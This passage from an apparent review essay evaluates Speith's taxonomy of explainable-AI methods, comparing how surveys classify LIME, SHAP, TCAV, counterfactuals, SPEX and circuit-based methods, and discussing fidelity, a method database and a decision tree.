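SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are the inputs. Suppose the bank's average applicant earns €40,000, owes €8,000 and scores 0.72. Raising only the debt to the refused applicant's €15,000 lowers the score to 0.50, and reducing only the income to the refused applicant's €30,000 lowers it to 0.60. Changing both gives 0.40, the refused applicant's score.

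Changing debt lowers the score by 0.22 if debt changes first and by 0.20 if it changes after income, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.21. The same calculation gives −0.11 for income. Together they account for the full difference of 0.32. This method requires four scores for two inputs but more than a million for twenty, so SHAP uses approximations.

The result also depends on how the method leaves an input out. The bank could replace the applicant's debt with the average debt, or with debts typical of people on the same income. Sarpong and Commey explain that the two choices give the same result only when the inputs are independent, which income and debt rarely are.

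SHAP's varied labels in Speith's table hardly conflict. "Feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance" are three names for the same result, and "numerical" describes its format. The table has a single row for SHAP, although McDermid and colleagues distinguish KernelSHAP, which works on any model, from TreeSHAP, which works only on models built from decision trees.

LIME is variously classified under "surrogate model", "simplification" and "feature importance". Speith explains that the first two terms mean the same thing. McDermid and colleagues, who use "feature importance", agree with the others about how LIME works, but they classify it by what the user reads from the formula, which is how much each input mattered.

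Belle and Papantonis classify LIME as simplification and SHAP as feature relevance, which is harder to defend. They describe SHAP as building a linear model around one case and using its coefficients as importance scores, and they call the two methods closely related. By that description, both methods belong in both categories.

### Which complaints survive

Speith's complaint about names holds up best. Most of the apparent conflicts in the second table disappear once the reader knows how broadly each author uses a term, but learning this takes a close reading of several papers. Speith's own slip over DeepLIFT slightly supports his complaint, because it suggests that even a specialist can misread another author's categories. He did not test how newcomers cope with such categories.

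Speith's claim that papers with comparable categories still classify methods differently is much weaker. His most detailed example, the supposed reversal, depended on one wrong entry and one broader heading. The better examples come from Belle and Papantonis's survey, which puts very similar methods in different categories.

Speith concedes in his introduction that it is "only reasonable" for taxonomies with different focuses to have some discrepancies. He adds in a footnote that such discrepancies would defeat the purpose of a taxonomy in a strict sense, such as an ontology. He is more lenient and compares his position to explanatory pluralism, the view in philosophy of science that several explanations of the same thing can be legitimate. He also blames most of the problems on the field's youth and rapid growth rather than on the taxonomies themselves. His remaining complaint, that the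 differences may confuse newcomers and give them a poor picture of XAI, is practical and reasonable.

Agreement on a category can also mislead readers into treating its methods as interchangeable. LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all produce feature scores, but such methods can rank features differently for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. A bank that replaced one feature-relevance method with another could therefore give a refused applicant a different main reason.

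## The combined taxonomy, the database and the decision tree, and their later use

Speith's remedy for the mixed trees is to ask each question separately. He takes the conceptual approach as his base, adds functioning and result as dimensions of their own, and includes output format as well. An author then no longer has to choose between "local" and "visual" for the same method, because the two labels answer different questions. His diagram has these dimensions and categories:

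| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Stage | Ante-hoc; post-hoc |
| Applicability (post-hoc only) | Model-agnostic; model-specific |
| Scope | Local; global |
| Functioning | Perturbations; structure leveraging; meta-explanation; architecture modification |
| Result | Feature relevance; surrogate models; examples |
| Output format | Numerical; rules; textual; visual; mixed; arguments; model |
| Other | Problem type (such as classification); input data (such as categorical or pictorial) |

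Vilone and Longo supplied the first five output formats. Speith adds "arguments" for explanations that show which features counted for and against a decision. He also adds "model" for surrogate or modified models that are not turned into a chart or text, often because another method will use them next. As Speith notes, an argument can itself consist of text, pictures or numbers, so "arguments" overlaps with other formats.

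Speith does not assume that the categories within a dimension exclude each other. His example is LIME, which produces both a surrogate model and feature relevance. He expects most methods to be either local or global but allows exceptions there too. SHAP is a good candidate, since a bank can use it to explain one refusal, or average the sizes of each input's contributions over all applicants to rank the inputs for the whole model. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) list SHAP among local methods and "Global SHAP Values" among global ones.

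Speith had earlier counted extracting examples as a way of functioning as well as a result, because some methods find examples in ways that fit none of his other categories. The combined taxonomy keeps examples only as a result, so a method that picks typical cases straight from the training data has no obvious category for its way of functioning.

### Four familiar methods

The table below classifies four post-hoc methods. Speith does not give the entries marked with an asterisk, which follow from how each method works. The other entries come from his discussion or his comparison of earlier taxonomies.

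| Method | Applicability | Scope | Functioning | Result | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Model-agnostic* | Local | Perturbations | Surrogate model; feature relevance | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Model-specific* | Local* | Perturbations; structure leveraging* | Feature relevance | Visual |
| TCAV | Model-specific* | Global | Meta-explanation; structure leveraging* | Feature relevance | Numerical |
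| Counterfactual explanation | Model-agnostic* | Local | Perturbations* | Feature relevance; examples | Textual* |

LIME, which fitted all four categories of the mixed trees, causes no trouble here because separate dimensions keep different questions apart. They don't fix loose definitions, so the functioning column is weaker. Speith places gradients in a different category than Samek and Müller do. A user can enter both categories for Integrated Gradients, which avoids a false choice, but the two labels are informative only to someone who knows how broadly each author meant them.

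They also make the taxonomy much bigger. A post-hoc method with one value for each of applicability, scope, functioning, result and output format could occupy 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 336 positions. Speith doesn't give this count, and it is somewhat too high, because a model-agnostic method cannot depend on a model's structure or change its architecture. Excluding those combinations leaves 252 positions, or 588 if a method can have any combination of the three results. Most of these positions are probably empty. Still, answering five questions with at most seven options each is far less work than filling in Sokol and Flach's 36 requirements. Speith's claim that the level of detail is adequate for most purposes seems fair.

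### Feature relevance and fidelity

Speith applies his taxonomy to TCAV and counterfactuals, the two methods whose earlier classifications he found furthest apart. He puts both under feature relevance and admits that this hides a difference. A counterfactual concerns the inputs the model receives, such as debt, while TCAV concerns a concept the user has defined, such as stripes. He therefore suggests subcategories of feature relevance for different kinds of feature. He also warns that earlier taxonomies with such subcategories differ even more in those than in their main categories.

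These subcategories would separate TCAV from counterfactuals, but they would group counterfactuals with SHAP, since both concern the model's inputs. Yet SHAP shows the refused applicant how much their debt counted against them, while a counterfactual shows how much lower it would have to be for approval. It would be simpler to list counterfactuals under examples as well, as the table above does. Speith's taxonomy allows this, but he mentions only feature relevance in his discussion.

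Speith also names fidelity, or how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, as a possible additional dimension. He regards it as a matter of degree and expects model-specific methods to have higher fidelity because they use the model's internals. Fidelity matters more when the stakes are higher, and he accepts that some cases may require the ante-hoc models that Rudin recommends.

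Fidelity would be harder to add than output format, because a method's level of fidelity depends on the model, the data and the test. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiment, LIME's score rose considerably once they allowed rescaling. Definitions of fidelity also differ. *XAIR* (2023), a review of 227 earlier articles, treats fidelity as essential but requires explanations to describe the model correctly "in the entire feature space". LIME does not meet that standard because it is designed to aim only at local fidelity. An entry for fidelity would have to name the test along with the score, because "high" or "low" alone would mislead people.

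Putting fidelity on the same level as the other dimensions may also be wrong. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that the goals of XAI depend on each other, and that trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness. If so, someone choosing a method should check its fidelity before asking whether it explains with a chart or text.

### SPEX and methods that describe a model's parts

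Methods newer than Speith's paper are a harder test. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) explains the outputs of language models by looking for words that matter in combination. In one of its examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although the words are positive only as a pair.

A small example with invented scores shows what such methods miss. Suppose a model gives the full sentence +1. If a researcher masks either "never" or "fails", the score drops to −1, and if they mask both, it returns to +1. Let *a* be 1 when "never" is present and 0 when it is masked, and let *b* do the same for "fails". Then

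score = (−1)^(*a* + *b*)

gives the right answer in all four cases. Adding "never" raises the score by 2 if "fails" is there and lowers it by 2 if it is not, so on average the word has no effect at all. The whole effect belongs to the pair.

SPEX writes a model's output as a sum of terms like this one, each for a different set of words, which is a kind of Fourier transform. Checking every set is impossible for long texts, since 1,000 words form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few sets usually matter. It uses an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from a noisy channel, to choose which words to mask, so that the changes in the output show which sets matter. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, while earlier methods for interactions managed about 20. Kang and colleagues measured fidelity by masking inputs at random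 and comparing the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs. For long inputs, SPEX's fidelity was up to 20% better than that of methods that score inputs one by one.

The combined taxonomy gives SPEX and LIME the same entries. Both are model-agnostic and local, work by perturbation, and produce a surrogate model that shows feature relevance. The taxonomy therefore cannot record the main difference between them, which is whether a score belongs to one feature or to several together. Speith's subcategories of feature relevance could record it if they covered the number of features as well as the kind.

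Methods that describe a model's internal parts are a more serious problem. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) discusses one such method, Contextual Decomposition for Transformers (CD-T), which researchers applied to a language model that assigns a prostate cancer score to pathology reports. CD-T uses a collection of reports to find a stable circuit of attention heads, the components that determine which words the model relates to each other. It then lists the words those heads attend to most.

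The list of words fits the ordinary category of feature relevance. The circuit has no result category, because it is not a surrogate, an example or a score for an input. Its scope is also unclear, because a circuit is one part of the model but contributes to many predictions. Sparse autoencoders raise the same difficulty. Researchers train these additional networks to break a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. A description of one feature explains neither a particular output nor the whole model.

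Having only "local" and "global" as options for scope leads to strange placements. Paterakis and colleagues classify Network Dissection as local, although it matches human concepts to what an image network has learned and does not explain any single prediction. A dimension for the part of the model being explained would help, with options such as the whole model, a layer, a circuit or a single unit, and it would be easy to add to Speith's design.

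A method's category in the taxonomy also doesn't show whether the method is any good, which matters at least as much to someone choosing one. Sanchez and Yu instead grade methods on five tiers of evidence. The first tier includes fidelity, and the last requires new experiments or interventions that confirm what the explanations suggested. They judge that SPEX partly meets three tiers and does not address the other two. They object that CD-T's circuits show how computation flows through the model, which a urologist cannot readily translate into a clinical reason.

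### The database and the decision tree

Speith outlines the database and the decision tree but leaves building them to future research. He wants the database because a taxonomy with few classified methods has little practical use. A psychologist, for example, could search it by result and output format to find every method that shows feature relevance visually. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets come close to this, but Speith wants a collection that people can search, sort and use to compare methods.

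Other researchers have published parts of such a collection. Schwalbe and Finzel's *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) classifies more than 50 methods by the main aspects of its own taxonomy. Innani, You and colleagues' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) classifies methods for analysing images of tissue and lists their strengths, limitations and recommended checks. Both collections are tables in a paper, so readers can't easily filter them or correct an entry. Corrections would matter because Speith's own comparison almost certainly mislabels DeepLIFT. A good database would need a definition for every category and a source for every entry.

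Speith models the decision tree on work by Vijay Arya and colleagues, who built a taxonomy from questions developers might ask themselves. In the loan example, the tree might work like this. The scoring model already exists, so the bank needs a post-hoc method. If the model's supplier keeps its internals secret, the method has to be model-agnostic. The applicant is asking about one refusal, so a local explanation is enough. They need feature relevance, which leads to LIME or SHAP, if they want to know what counted against them, or a counterfactual if they want to know what to change.

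Arya and colleagues use each question only once, but Speith would repeat similar questions on several branches so that people with different purposes can arrive at the same method. He also imagines separate trees for areas where lives are at stake and for researchers outside computer science.

The last step in such a tree depends on what users can do with an explanation, and some of the evidence goes against Speith's expectations. He sees surrogate models as a tool for experts, but Paterakis and colleagues describe a study of 36 people in which the non-experts prioritized surrogates of the whole model, while the machine-learning experts concentrated on how the system had built its models. Speith also thinks psychology supports the use of examples, because people relate new cases to typical ones they already know. But in another study that Paterakis and colleagues describe, explanations based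 on examples or rules often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong, and did not significantly improve people's performance. A tree that sends lay users to examples because examples are easy to understand could therefore make a bad model more convincing.

Paterakis and colleagues have also compiled much of the content needed for a decision tree in a bank of 112 questions about data, models and results. They link representative questions to methods and to three kinds of user. For instance, they link "What changes can I make without changing the prediction?" to Anchors, a method that finds if-then rules. They credit two earlier sets of questions for the idea. Their bank is a list without branches, so users have to find the right question themselves. Innani and colleagues cover only five clinical questions but give more guidance, matching the questions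 to recommended methods and to ways of checking those methods.

### How later authors have used the review

*XAIR* repeats Speith's diagnosis almost word for word, including his view that the field is "too broad and complex" for a single useful taxonomy, and cites him on the competing approaches. It then organises the literature differently, by five steps of software development, from analysing requirements to deployment. It also reports that reviews have shifted since 2018 from general overviews towards particular methods and applications, and concludes that the need for generic reviews has been met. This weakens the case for another general taxonomy but fits Speith's further suggestion of taxonomies for narrow areas of application.

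Paterakis and colleagues cite Speith on "misleading nomenclature" just before they present their own taxonomy of explanations for model outputs. Their summary table lists example-based, local and global methods side by side, which is the kind of mixing he criticised, since a counterfactual is both example-based and local. Their text avoids this overlap by first dividing post-hoc methods into example-based and feature-based ones, then classifying only the feature-based ones as local or global. But this leaves no place to record that a counterfactual explains a single decision.

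The pathology taxonomy by Innani and colleagues uses stage, applicability (which they call "type") and scope as independent dimensions. These distinctions were common before Speith's review, so the resemblance is not evidence of his influence. The taxonomy is still a useful test of his decision to add more dimensions. Innani and colleagues report that most methods in pathology are post-hoc, model-specific and local, so the three core dimensions hardly separate them. They add five families of methods, based on backpropagation, perturbation, features, concepts and examples. Some of these names describe how a method works, and others describe what it produces. As in Belle and Papantonis's survey, LIME and SHAP end up in different groups. The concept-based family is an improvement, though, because TCAV fits naturally in it.

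The closest counterpart to Speith's review is the synthesis by Schwalbe and Finzel. They searched Google Scholar systematically, scanned the first 300 results of each search, followed references and reviewed more than 70 surveys, over 50 of which they describe. The journal received their paper in March 2021, more than a year before Speith's appeared, so the project did not start from his. They found that even the most detailed lists of method properties each contained some that the others lacked. This supports Speith's complaint about the lack of consensus, and their sample is much larger and less selective than his eleven papers. However, they also stress how much the taxonomies overlap.

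Their own taxonomy covers the problem to be explained, the method that explains it and the metrics for judging the explanation. It therefore includes evaluation, whereas Speith leaves fidelity for later. But they aimed for completeness, while Speith wanted a taxonomy small enough to use.

Schwalbe and Finzel also disagree with Speith about what newcomers should read. Speith singles out the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues when he recommends the mixed approach to people new to XAI. Schwalbe and Finzel rate that survey as suitable for practitioners and researchers but not for beginners, and give it the lowest of five marks for detail on each method. They call the book chapter by Guidotti and colleagues, which uses separate dimensions, beginner-friendly. These ratings are their own judgement, untested on readers, but they are another reason to doubt that the mixed approach is the best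 place to start.

Speith seems to have moved on to other questions. The University of Bayreuth lists his publications up to 2026, and no title after the 2022 review mentions a database, a decision tree or a revised taxonomy of methods. Several concern how to evaluate explanations and what it means to understand a system. A 2023 paper proposes a taxonomy, but of the sources of opacity in computer systems. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* comes partly from Saarland University and was supported by the same German Research Foundation grant as the review. It cites Schwalbe and Finzel's synthesis and several of Speith's other papers, but not the review.
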